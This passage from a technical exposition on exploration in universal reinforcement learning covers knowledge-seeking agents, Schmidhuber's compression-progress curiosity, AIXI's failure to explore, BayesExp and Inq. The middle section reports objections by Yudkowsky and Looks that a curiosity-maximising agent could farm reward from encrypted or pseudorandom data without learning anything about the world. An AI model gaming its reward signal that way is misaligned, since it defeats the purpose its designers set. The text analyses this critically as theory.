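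log₂ [w(ν | h₂)/w(ν)] + log₂ [w(ν | h₃)/w(ν | h₂)] + … + log₂ [w(ν | hₙ₊₁)/w(ν | hₙ)] = log₂ [w(ν | hₙ₊₁)/w(ν)]

By the derivation above, the expected gain at any step is the average of such a logarithm, if one first draws the world ν according to the agent's weights and then draws the percepts from ν. The expected total over n steps is the same average applied to the right-hand side. Since no weight can exceed 1,

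expected total gain = Σ w(ν) · Eν log₂ [w(ν | hₙ₊₁)/w(ν)] ≤ Σ w(ν) · log₂ [1/w(ν)] = Ent(w)

where Eν stands for the expected value when ν produces the percepts. So the agent can never expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior. Cohen and colleagues use the same cancellation in their proofs. The limit applies to the expectation and not to each history, as the biased coin shows: its prior has an entropy of 1 bit, but the sequence heads, tails produces divergences of 1.268 bits.

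Dominance gives a limit of −log₂ w(ν) for each world ν, and the entropy of the prior is the average of these limits. This average is infinite for the weights 2^(−K(ν)), so Cohen and colleagues make it finite by using weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)), where ε is a small positive number.

Because the agent's total expected information gain is finite, large gains must become rare. If the prior has an entropy of 100 bits, the agent can expect at most 10,000 steps in its lifetime that each offer an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies this to an agent that sometimes lets a human mentor control an episode to learn from what happens. The agent does this with probability p, which is at most a constant η times the information it would expect to gain from the mentor's episode. The expected gain if the mentor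 takes control is therefore at least p/η bits. Since this happens with probability p, the agent's overall expected gain from the episode is at least p²/η bits. The sum of these expected gains over all episodes is finite, so p must shrink towards zero.

### Predicting the results of actions not taken

The main theorem about KL-KSA concerns actions that it never tries. AIXI's forecasts for such actions may stay wrong for ever, as in the example of the two buttons. Orseau et al. prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. In symbols, for every policy π,

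KL(μ, ξ | π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability one

where the left side is the divergence between the real world's forecast and the mixture's forecast of everything that would happen from step t onwards if the agent switched to π.

The proof uses the fact that KL-KSA always follows the most informative policy available. If the agent can learn almost nothing more from that policy, it can learn almost nothing more from any other. An agent has nothing left to learn from a policy only if it can already predict the policy's results.

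To turn this into a proof, it is simplest to take an agent that counts all future information equally, however distant. Four conditions are then enough:

- The real world μ is among the hypotheses and starts with a positive weight.
- The prior has finite entropy, so that the total information has a finite expected value.
- The horizon has no end and no discounting, so that a plan which is best at the start stays best while the agent carries it out.
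- A best policy exists.

The last condition can fail. Suppose the agent can press a button only once, and pressing it at step t reveals 1 − 1/t bits. The agent would always learn slightly more by pressing one step later, but it learns nothing if it never presses, so for every policy there is a better one.

Let V*(hₜ) be the highest information value that any policy has after hₜ. The expected total over the agent's life is finite, so the part after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. Because the agent follows a best policy, this part is the expected value of V*(hₜ). On average, V*(hₜ) never rises from one step to the next, because the agent uses up information and cannot create any. A nonnegative quantity with this property converges on almost every history, and here the limit is zero because the expected value shrinks to zero. This argument uses the agent's own probabilities ξ. But ξ gives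 every event at least w(μ) times its real probability, so any event with probability zero under ξ, including V*(hₜ) failing to converge to zero, also has probability zero in the real world.

The proof also needs the weight of the real world to stay away from zero. Cohen and colleagues show this using the inverse of the weight, 1/w(μ | hₜ). When the percepts come from μ, the expected value of this inverse at the next step equals its present value, which makes it a martingale. A martingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability one, so the weight does not approach zero. By a standard inequality, the chance that the weight ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

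These results fit together through the weighted sum of divergences. For any policy π, the information value is a sum over worlds in which no term is negative, so the term for μ alone cannot exceed it:

w(μ | hₜ) · KL(μ, ξ | π, hₜ) ≤ V_IG(π, hₜ) ≤ V*(hₜ)

Dividing by the weight gives

KL(μ, ξ | π, hₜ) ≤ V*(hₜ)/w(μ | hₜ)

The numerator goes to zero and the denominator does not, which proves the theorem. If the best policy is worth 0.001 bits and the real world has a weight of 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.01 bits for every policy. The squared error in a probability is never larger than the divergence, a fact Cohen and colleagues use, so no forecast can be off by more than 0.1. Their own proof uses a similar argument for an agent that seeks reward but explores at random in proportion to what it expects to learn.

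The same inequality helps resolve a discrepancy in the literature. Leike and Hutter state that KL-KSA is strongly asymptotically optimal, by its own measure of value, in the class of deterministic computable environments, while Aslanides states that it is asymptotically optimal in general environments. Under the four conditions above, the wider claim holds. The mixture gives each possible future at least w(μ | hₜ) times its true probability, so even a planner that knew μ could not expect to increase the agent's information by more than V*(hₜ)/w(μ | hₜ) bits. This bound goes to zero, so the agent's shortfall relative to such a planner does too.

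### What learning the true environment means

Orseau et al. describe the agent as learning the true environment, by which they mean that it learns to predict it. The agent may never identify which of its hypotheses is true. If two worlds give the same forecasts for every policy, no percept can change the ratio of their weights, and the agent has no incentive to distinguish them.

The forecasts also start from the agent's present situation. Suppose the agent faces two doors, and opening either one permanently locks the other. Once it opens the left door, worlds that differ only in what is behind the right door will give it the same observations. Its forecasts can then become perfect even though it will never learn what is behind the right door. Orseau et al. show that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, but here either choice prevents it from learning what is behind the other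 door.

Some hypotheses keep a little weight even though the agent could in principle refute them. Aslanides gives the example of a world in which emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No emerald seen before then is evidence against this hypothesis, and once Tuesday has passed, there is another hypothesis with a later date. If emeralds stay green, the theorem implies that the combined weight of all the worlds in which the agent could ever see a blue one goes to zero, but not that it reaches zero on any particular day.

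Uncertainty due to chance also remains. An agent that has learned everything about the biased coin still knows only that the next toss has a 0.9 probability of landing heads. If nothing else is left to discover, every policy has a value of zero, and the definition of KL-KSA no longer determines what the agent does.

Finally, the theorem gives no time by which the forecasts must be accurate, and the agent cannot tell from its own expectations how accurate they are. In the ideal case it can compute V*(hₜ), but it does not know which world is μ, so it does not know the weight by which to divide. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.999999 to a world in which a button does nothing, and the remaining millionth to the real world, in which the button turns on a light. It expects to gain about 0.00002 bits of information from pressing the button, and its forecast of what would happen is almost entirely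 wrong. Under the four conditions it will eventually correct this forecast, but it may leave the button alone as long as it expects to learn more from other actions.

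## Seeking better compression of past experience

KL-KSA starts with every computable world as a hypothesis, each with its proper weight. A real learner has to search for its hypotheses, and it may have all the evidence it needs years before it finds the hypothesis that explains that evidence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed an objective that rewards this search. His agent stores everything it observes and runs a compressor, a program that tries to encode the record in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.

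*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) takes physics as its model. No general method finds the shortest program for given data, so physicists look for laws that describe their observations a little better than the best law so far. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the description of many falling apples. Einstein's theory saves further bits by explaining cases in which Newton's predictions fail.

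On this view, an agent in a dark room soon has nothing to gain, because it can't compress its record any further. The same is true of an agent watching a screen of white noise, because noise can't be compressed. Schmidhuber's agent therefore leaves both to look for data that it can't yet compress but can learn to compress. Shannon-KSA would choose the screen, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would choose the dark room.

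### From prediction errors to saved bits

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) credits Schmidhuber with the first formal computational methods for artificial curiosity. The earliest, from 1990, used two neural networks. One predicted the agent's sensory inputs, and the other chose actions and received reward in proportion to the first one's errors. The design depended on the predictor improving where its errors were large. The predictor never improves on a source of noise, so this agent has the same weakness as Shannon-KSA. The agent can also get stuck on data that follow a rule too complicated for the predictor to learn.

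In 1991 Schmidhuber therefore changed the reward from the predictor's errors to the reduction in those errors. In one of his two implementations, an extra network learned to predict how much the predictor was about to change. Noise shifts a predictor back and forth with little net change over time, and the extra network could learn to expect this.

In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber adapted the idea to worlds that involve chance. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes their reward as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictor's probabilities for the next events before and after an observation. KL-KSA applies the same divergence to beliefs about whole worlds, so the two rewards can differ. For example, an observation that rules out a world whose only peculiarity lies a hundred steps ahead changes KL-KSA's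 beliefs but not the forecast of the next event.

The divergence also measures how many bits a better forecast saves. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to events that are forecast as more likely. If a predictor assumes a coin is fair and then learns that it lands heads nine times in ten, updating its code saves an average of 0.53 bits per toss, which is the divergence between the two forecasts.

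Statistics of this kind miss some regularities. Schmidhuber's example is π, whose digits look random to any learner that predicts the next digit from the last few, although a short program computes them all. To find such patterns, a learner has to search among programs. In a system from 1997, two opposing modules wrote programs as experiments and bet on the results, and the loser of each bet gave reward to the winner. A module could therefore gain only from regularities that its opponent had not yet learned.

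Schmidhuber (2007) later gave the general theory in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter, so interestingness is the rate of change of beauty. The 2008 paper uses the same mechanism to explain why infants explore, why jokes are funny and why people tire of a song they have heard ten times in a row. The 2010 paper restates the theory and compares it with the work of other researchers.

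### The reward formula

Write C(p, h) for the number of bits that a compressor p needs for the history h. When learning replaces the compressor p_old with p_new, the reward in its simplest form is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

The old and new compressors have to be scored on the same history. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 random binary digits and then sees 100 more. Comparing the old compressor's score on the first 1,000 digits with the new one's score on all 1,100 would give a reward of −100 bits, even though the new compressor is no worse. When both are scored on all 1,100 digits, their scores are equal and the reward is zero.

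The formula assumes that the agent keeps its whole record. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" because they are the only basis for anything the agent can know, and he estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of them. If half of its 10¹⁴ synapses store 6 bits each, the brain can hold about 100,000 bits for each second of a life of three billion seconds, roughly the rate needed for a film at reasonable resolution.

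The simplest way to define C is as the length of p, where p is a program that prints the history. The smallest possible value of C is then the Kolmogorov complexity of the history. Nobody can compute this minimum in general, but the agent doesn't need it, because the reward depends only on the difference in length between two programs it has.

In practice, a compressor usually consists of a model and a list of corrections. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model for which the two together take the fewest bits. This prevents memorisation from counting as compression, because a model that contains the entire record needs no corrections but is as long as the record. Schmidhuber notes that predictions based on this principle converge to the correct ones under general conditions, though more slowly than Solomonoff's.

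He also offers a measure that includes the program's running time τ:

C(p, h) = length of p + log₂ τ

Halving a program's running time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. For a program that computes π, a trillion steps would count as about 40 bits, which is little if the program replaces a table of a million digits.

A worked example uses two strings of 1,000 binary digits. The first repeats the block 1000100100 a hundred times. The second comes from tossing a fair coin and contains 507 ones. The compressor first treats each digit as a fair coin toss, then as a toss of a coin biased to match the measured share of ones, and then looks for repeated blocks. The example assumes that stating the share of ones takes 10 bits, and that stating the block takes 10 bits plus 40 for the instruction to repeat it. It ignores running time.

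| Model tried | Patterned string (bits) | Reward | Random string (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | | 1,000 | |
| Coin with the measured share of ones | 891 | 109 | 1,010, so the agent keeps the fair coin | 0 |
| Repeated block | 50 | 841 | 1,000, since no block repeats | 0 |
| Further study | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The patterned string yields a total reward of 950 bits and then becomes boring. The random string never yields any reward, and a better compressor would almost certainly not help. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in a thousand random strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

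Adding up the rewards over a whole life makes it easier to see what the agent is after. New data enter the record at whatever cost the compressor of that moment needs for them, and each reward is a later reduction of the total. All the intermediate costs cancel, which leaves

total reward = bits the data cost on arrival − bits the whole record costs at the end

with the length of the first compressor included in the first term. Noise is expensive on arrival and stays expensive. Darkness is cheap throughout. The agent does best with data that look patternless when they arrive and later turn out to be simple.

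The agent also needs a way to steer towards such data, and Schmidhuber uses reinforcement learning for this. In his example, red boxes each contain a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes contain noise. The agent has so far been rewarded only for opening red boxes, so it learns to open the next unopened one. It can thus learn to predict where it will make progress in parts of the world it has not yet explored.

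Oudeyer and colleagues, who work on curious robots, criticized the earlier versions for comparing a predictor's error just before and just after a single experience, because the difference may reflect chance as much as learning. Schmidhuber replies that the 1991 system was built to let such fluctuations cancel out, and that the problem disappears if the agent always tests its predictor on its entire history. The second reply is sound in theory, but each full test takes longer as the history grows, and Schmidhuber says the systems built so far have used only parts of it.

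### Reward for computation as well as evidence

KL-KSA's beliefs depend only on its history, because Bayes' rule assigns exactly one set of weights to each history. An ideal reasoner has those weights as soon as the last percept arrives. If it then observes nothing for an hour, its information gain is zero.

Schmidhuber's agent can gain a large reward in that hour. In the example, the agent had already recorded all 1,000 digits when its compressor found the repeated block, and this discovery gave the agent a reward of 841 bits. Schmidhuber lists learning to compress existing data as one of two ways an agent can have fun. The other is to act to get new data and learn to compress those.

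An ideal Solomonoff predictor could never have made this discovery, because its prior already includes the hypothesis that the block repeats. If the 50-bit description is a program on the reference machine, the predictor's total surprise over all 1,000 digits is at most 50 bits, and it would predict the string almost perfectly after a few repetitions. Such a predictor can still get closer to the truth through new evidence, but not through further thought.

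Bayesian information gain measures what an observation reveals to a learner who immediately draws every conclusion from it, while compression progress measures how far a particular learner has come in drawing those conclusions. A mathematician who proves a theorem from known axioms gains no information in KL-KSA's sense, but may well find a shorter description of many recorded facts.

The drawback is that the reward depends on the learner. Two agents with the same history receive different rewards if their compressors differ, and the one that starts with the worse compressor has more reward to gain. Schmidhuber regards this dependence as a strength of the theory because he thinks it explains why listeners who have studied the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than those who have not.

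The total reward also no longer has a fixed limit like the one that the prior's entropy sets for KL-KSA. A limited learner can repeatedly fail to compress data from a very short program, and it collects a new reward each time somebody then shows it the solution.

### Data arranged to be decoded

Schmidhuber presented the theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting during the talk, objected that finding the essence of things is only one part of intelligence. It gave the example of a Jackson Pollock painting, which may have fractals behind it, though people admire the picture and not the equations. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Schmidhuber does not claim that people prefer the short description. In his account, viewers get pleasure from the progress they make while looking, and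 they need not be able to say what the regularity is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more serious objection in the question session. He treated the theory as a proposal for what a powerful machine should value and asked what would best satisfy that goal. His answer was a device that picks a random secret key, uses it to encrypt a highly regular stream of 1s and 0s, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key.

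Suppose the stream is a million zeros and the key has 256 bits. The encrypted stream looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Once the agent has the key, it can replace that record with the key, the decryption program and the instruction to write a million zeros, which saves nearly a million bits. The device then picks another key and repeats the process. Unlike Newton's law, which the agent can discover only once, the device yields a reward in every round, and the formula for the total reward ranks it close to the best possible experience. Yet all the agent learns about the world is which keys the device picked.

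An ideal Bayesian agent would not value the device in this way. It could in effect try every key, so it would identify the one in use from the first few hundred encrypted digits and would not be surprised when the key was revealed. It would gain at most about 256 bits from each round. If the device draws its keys at random, KL-KSA learns to treat them as noise and loses interest. The trick works on Schmidhuber's agent because it has too little computation to break the code, and the theory was designed for agents with such limits.

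How often it works depends on what counts as the compressor. If the compressor is a program that prints one particular history, it has to contain every new key, and every key brings a new saving. Schmidhuber's simplest measure, program length, uses this kind of compressor. But the compressor could also be a general procedure, like file-compression software, that reads the whole history before encoding it. Once such a procedure has learned to look for a key and apply it, the old version compresses the next stream as well as the new version does, so the reward is zero. The device would then have to keep changing its encryption method.

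Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argues more broadly that people who first hear of the problem of building a safe self-improving AI often propose a simple design that they expect to suffice. He recommends detailed learning of human values instead. His example of the device shows that an agent which maximises compression progress may have better options than science, though not that compression progress is useless as a motive for learning. Similarly, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that several other curiosity rewards need not lead to the most informative experience.

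### Pseudorandom numbers and the cost of time

Steve Rayhawk suggested a similar case to Moshe Looks in the same year, and *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) works it out. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a random number, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. The agent generates 2n digits from a seed of n digits that it has not looked at. Then it looks up the seed and stores it in place of the sequence. This saves about n bits, and the agent can make n as large as it likes, though most people would find the exercise very uninteresting.

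Looks points out that the saving depends on whether the agent counts running time as well as program length, and on which programs it can find. If only length counts, the agent could store the first n digits or so and an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces them. That program is about as long as one that contains the seed, so an agent that has already found that program gains nothing by looking up the seed. If running time counts too, the long search makes this program worse than one that contains the seed. The table below applies Schmidhuber's formula to n = 1,000, leaving out the short code for the generator and allowing one step per digit.

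| What the program stores | Length (bits) | log₂ of running time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 digits | 2,000 | 11 | 2,011 |
| The first 1,000 digits, with a search through every seed | 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,010 |
| The seed | 1,000 | 11 | 1,011 |

By this measure, the seed yields a gain of about 1,000 bits. Looks calculates a much smaller gain, on the order of log n, or 10 bits here. He counts n + log n for the search, but that covers only its running time. The program must also store enough digits to single out one seed among 2ⁿ, which takes another n bits. This correction strengthens his objection, because the measure Schmidhuber recommends for limited agents then gives the seed trick almost the full reward.

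Looks proposes weighting the data so that a machine would earn something for compressing books or images of human faces but nothing for compressing pseudorandom digits. He admits that this is less elegant. It also loses part of the objective's appeal, because somebody now has to decide which data matter, much as a teacher has to decide AIXI's rewards. Schmidhuber discussed the paper with Looks but does not appear to have published a reply to it or to Yudkowsky.

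Looks's second criticism concerns how people discount future rewards. Experiments suggest that humans and many animals value a reward r that is t units of time away at roughly r/(1 + t), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A person offered 5 units of reward now or 10 units in three days takes the 5, because the later reward is worth only 10/4 = 2.5 today. If both rewards are ten days further off, they are worth 5/11 = 0.45 and 10/14 = 0.71, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. When the ten days have passed, the person switches to the smaller reward, a reversal that never happens with exponential discounting.

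A person who discounts in this way can't follow Schmidhuber's advice to look at a painting in whatever order yields the most compression progress, because they keep choosing quick insights over larger ones that take longer. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer works that control the pace for them, even if they learn less in total. This counts against compression progress as a complete theory of human taste. It matters less for a machine, because its designers can choose how it discounts. Schmidhuber advises against discounting where it can be avoided.

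In most cases, Schmidhuber does not intend curiosity to be a machine's only motive. In his formalism, the agent maximises a combination of external reward and compression progress, such as their sum. He grants that an ideal agent such as AIXI would not need this addition, since it would discover for itself whether curiosity helps it collect reward. He argues for building curiosity in because a machine with limited computing power and rare external rewards can't practically learn this from scratch. He assumes that a better explanation of the past is useful for whatever comes next, but concedes that one can always construct environments where it is not and where curiosity harms the agent.

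## Seeking knowledge only for the sake of reward

Schmidhuber's remark that AIXI would need no built-in curiosity reflects a different view, in which knowledge has no value of its own, so an agent should give up reward to gain it only if it expects to get more reward in return. Researchers who hold this view disagree about whether AIXI makes this tradeoff correctly.

### What information is worth in reward

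According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the best policy under an agent's beliefs already strikes the right balance between collecting reward and gathering information. Information matters because the agent can use it to collect more reward later. A separate curiosity bonus would then only distort the agent's choice of actions.

In the two-button example from the first section, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 per press. The right one gives 1 in world A, which has a weight of 0.3, and nothing in world B. Over m steps without discounting, pressing left every time yields 0.5m. Trying the right button first and then keeping to the better one yields 0.3m + 0.7 × 0.5 × (m − 1), or 0.65m − 0.35, which is 0.15m − 0.35 more. The difference turns positive at three steps, as in the first section, and reaches 14.65 at a hundred. KL-KSA values the first press of the right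 button at 0.88 bits for any m. If a lever only changed the colour of a lamp and did not affect reward, AIXI would place no value on learning what it did.

Leike gives an example in which extra exploration reduces reward. A gambling machine has n + 1 arms. The first arm always pays 1 − ε, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and a discount of 0.9 per step, the Bayesian reward-maximiser keeps pulling the first arm. Over 100 pulls, it loses 5 units of reward compared with an agent that knows the best arm. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random using the current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. In this example, it tries about 50 arms that pay nothing and loses about 50 units.

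Over a longer period the comparison reverses. Thompson sampling loses nothing more once it has found the best arm, while the Bayesian agent keeps losing 0.05 on every pull, which adds up to 50 units after 1,000 pulls. The Bayesian agent discounts future rewards too heavily for these later losses to change its choice. The disagreement is over how to judge an agent, not over the calculation. One standard is the discounted reward the agent can expect given its beliefs, and the other is whether it ends up acting well in the world it is actually in.

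### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI fails when judged by its performance in the real world. Leike restates and proves Orseau's 2010 result that no agent that maximises expected reward under a prior is asymptotically optimal if the hypotheses include all computable worlds. For each such agent, there is a world in which its shortfall is exactly one half at every step from some time on. Orseau calls the cause the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its present strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

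The proof starts with a world μ that has two actions. Action β gives a reward of 0.5. Action α sends the agent on a detour with no reward, then back to the start. A detour that begins at step t lasts until at most a fraction 1/t of the agent's discounted future remains. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a detour that begins at step 100 takes 459 steps.

AIXI must stop taking the detour after some step t₀. If it took the detour infinitely often, the real value of its policy at those steps would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so its expected value at those steps would also go to zero. But μ is deterministic and fits everything AIXI has seen, so it keeps at least its starting weight w(μ). AIXI's expected value therefore cannot fall below 0.5 × w(μ), because it could always follow the best policy for μ.

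Suppose a second world behaves like μ until t₀, after which α gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI receives the same percepts in both worlds, so it chooses β forever in both. In the second world, it therefore receives 0.5 per step when it could receive 1. A longer horizon does not help, because the detour in the proof grows with the horizon.

The proof needs a very wide class of worlds. Hutter proved that a Bayesian reward-maximiser is strongly asymptotically optimal in a narrower class, provided its horizon grows without limit. In this class, the world has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Exploring such a world to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, and as the horizon grows, those steps become a negligible part of the future the agent cares about.

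### Dogmatic priors

AIXI can also fail to explore from the very first step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct a prior that keeps AIXI on almost any policy one likes. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε. Then define a punishing world ν that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. The dogmatic mixture is

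ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

The mixture of ν and ξ still gives every computable world a positive weight, so it is universal. Both ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π. Their relative weights therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) however long it does so.

In the two-button example, let π be the policy of always pressing left and ε be 0.1. The table gives the value of each choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

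| Next action | Value in the punishing world (weight 0.909) | Value under ordinary beliefs (weight 0.091) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

The agent presses left, and would do so even if its ordinary beliefs made it certain that the right button gives a reward of 1. Pressing right once and receiving the reward would permanently rule out the punishing world, but the agent never does this. It would abandon its policy only if it expected a reward below about 0.09 from the left button. Leike and Hutter also apply the construction to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit. AIXI can get stuck on a policy that predicts one digit in three correctly, although random guessing would get half right.

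Changing the reference machine is enough to produce such a prior. In the example, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. For Solomonoff's predictor, 4 extra bits raise the limit on mistakes in a deterministic sequence by 4, but the same change can make AIXI lose half of the available reward at every step forever.

Ordinary learning would never correct the agent's beliefs, because the agent avoids the only action that could test them. It is therefore unsatisfying to reply that the agent acts correctly and only its beliefs are bad. Leike and Hutter accept that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting Bayes-optimally, but point out that how much they explore varies enormously with the prior.

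### BayesExp: exploring when there is enough to learn

AIXI's difficulty is a lack of suitable data. Leike shows that if an agent explores as KL-KSA does until some late step and then switches to AIXI's policy, that policy's value approaches the best achievable. But the agent does not know the real world, so it cannot tell when it has explored enough to switch.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring forever, each time for as long as its effective horizon. In another of Leike's examples, an agent can collect a small reward where it stands or walk down a corridor that may have a larger reward at the end. The end of the corridor is locked, and in some worlds it unlocks at step 1,000, in others at step 1,001, and so on. However often the agent has found it locked, it may have opened since, and the agent can find out only by walking the whole corridor.

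BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore introduced in his 2013 thesis, seeks knowledge for the sake of reward by combining AIXI with KL-KSA. According to Aslanides, the agent normally takes AIXI's action, but at each step it also computes the information it could expect to gain by following the best information-seeking policy up to its horizon. If this exceeds a threshold εₜ, which falls towards zero over time, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for a whole effective horizon. Somebody has to choose the thresholds, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes as the drawback of the method.

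*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains why this works. With a finite-entropy prior, the agent explores less often as it uses up the available information, and its forecasts for every course of action are approximately right whenever it is not exploring.

The theorem requires that the effective horizon Hₜ(ε) never shrinks over time, and that Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t. A rough calculation explains the second condition. Every exploration phase that starts before step t has an expected gain of at least εₜ, so the agent can expect at most Ent(w)/εₜ phases by then, where Ent(w) is the entropy of its prior. Each phase lasts at most Hₜ(εₜ) steps. The agent therefore spends at most a fraction Ent(w) · Hₜ(εₜ)/(εₜ · t) of its first t steps exploring, which goes to zero under the second condition. The table uses a prior with an entropy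 of 10 bits, a discount of 0.99 per step and a threshold of t^(−1/4).

| Step t | Threshold (bits) | Length of a phase | Limit on expected phases | Limit on share of time exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.032 | 344 | 316 | 11% |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 459 | 1,000 | 0.46% |
| 10 billion | 0.0032 | 573 | 3,162 | 0.018% |

These limits hold in the agent's own expectation. In the real world they may be larger by a factor of up to 1/w(μ), but that factor is fixed, so the share still goes to zero.

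The method fails if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. With a discount of 1/k², an exploration phase that begins at step 1,000 with a threshold of 0.01 lasts about 99,000 steps, so by its end the agent has spent nearly its whole life exploring. Leike cites Lattimore's proof that no deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal with such a horizon.

When the conditions hold, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, including stochastic ones. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because its shortfall can jump again in each new exploration phase. Leike and Hutter also give a limit-computable variant in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

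### Inq: exploring at random in proportion to what there is to learn

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds. Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors therefore lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof doesn't cover policies that make random choices. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring altogether. It explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but by then the chance that it explores at the next step is only one in a million. Its shortfall relative to the optimal policy can therefore go to zero while it continues to explore.

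Cohen and colleagues use randomness in this way in their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. An m-step expedition is a plan for the next m steps that covers every percept the agent might receive on the way. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain. It also keeps track of the expeditions it could have started earlier, so that it has some chance of completing them. At each step, it takes the next action of the m-step expedition that began k steps ago with probability

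ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where the information gain is the one it expected at the start of that expedition, and η is a constant. With the remaining probability, it takes AIXI's action.

The first term in the brackets caps each probability so that the sum is never more than 1. For expeditions of length m, k can take m values, from 0 to m − 1, so their caps add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), which equals 1/m − 1/(m + 1). Summed over all lengths, the caps total 1. One-step expeditions get at most 1/2 of this total, two-step expeditions 1/6 and three-step expeditions 1/12. The second term makes Inq explore less as it learns. For the biased coin from the section on KL-KSA, with η = 1, the chance of a toss made purely as a one-step expedition starts at 0.5, the cap, and falls to 0.211 before the second toss. Before the third it averages 0.115, because the cap applies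 again if the first two tosses differ, and before the fourth it averages 0.060.

Unlike BayesExp, Inq does not commit to an expedition. It completes an m-step expedition only if it randomly decides to continue at every step. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem inefficient, but if Inq were always locked into long expeditions, the value of its policy would repeatedly collapse.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, including those that involve chance. Nobody had known whether any policy could be. The theorem assumes a slightly adjusted universal prior with finite entropy and a bounded horizon, so the agent does not become ever more farsighted with age. A discount of 0.99 per step gives a bounded horizon, but a discount of 1/k² at step k does not. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be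 strongly asymptotically optimal in this class of worlds.

The proof extends the argument about limited information. For a fixed length m, the chance that Inq completes the best expedition is at least ρᵐ, and the information it would gain is at least ρ/η. Its expected gain over the next m steps is therefore at least ρᵐ⁺¹/η. These gains have a finite total, so ρ must go to zero. Since the cap for that length is a fixed number, this can happen only if the expected information gain goes to zero. The rest of the proof is the same as for KL-KSA, and Inq can eventually predict the results of every m-step plan.

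It remains to show that Inq chooses well with these forecasts and that exploration does not interrupt it too often. With a discount of 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. The proof then bounds the shortfall by four errors of 0.01 each plus the loss from exploration during those steps. Once the probability of exploring stays below about 1 in 46,000, that loss is also at most 0.01, so the total shortfall is at most 0.05. A longer stretch of steps and a lower probability of exploring can make the bound arbitrarily small.

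Cohen and colleagues also ran a simplified Inq in Aslanides's browser programs. The agent moves around a square grid with one dispenser, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent enters its cell. They compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. All the agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 random samples of possible futures and a discount of 0.99. For Inq, they set η to 1.

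The three agents performed about equally well on the small grid, but on the large one Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling often draws a hypothesis in which the dispenser is more than six steps away. The agent then sees no reward within reach and wanders at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to enter new cells.

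These experiments show that a version of Inq can run and explore sensibly, but they don't test its main theoretical advantage. Inq did no better than BayesExp, even though Inq is strongly optimal and BayesExp is only weakly optimal. Expeditions were limited to six steps, and exploring a grid with one dispenser requires little more than visiting new cells. The comparison also left out plain AIXI, so it doesn't show how much the added exploration raises or lowers reward.

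### Guarantees without information gain

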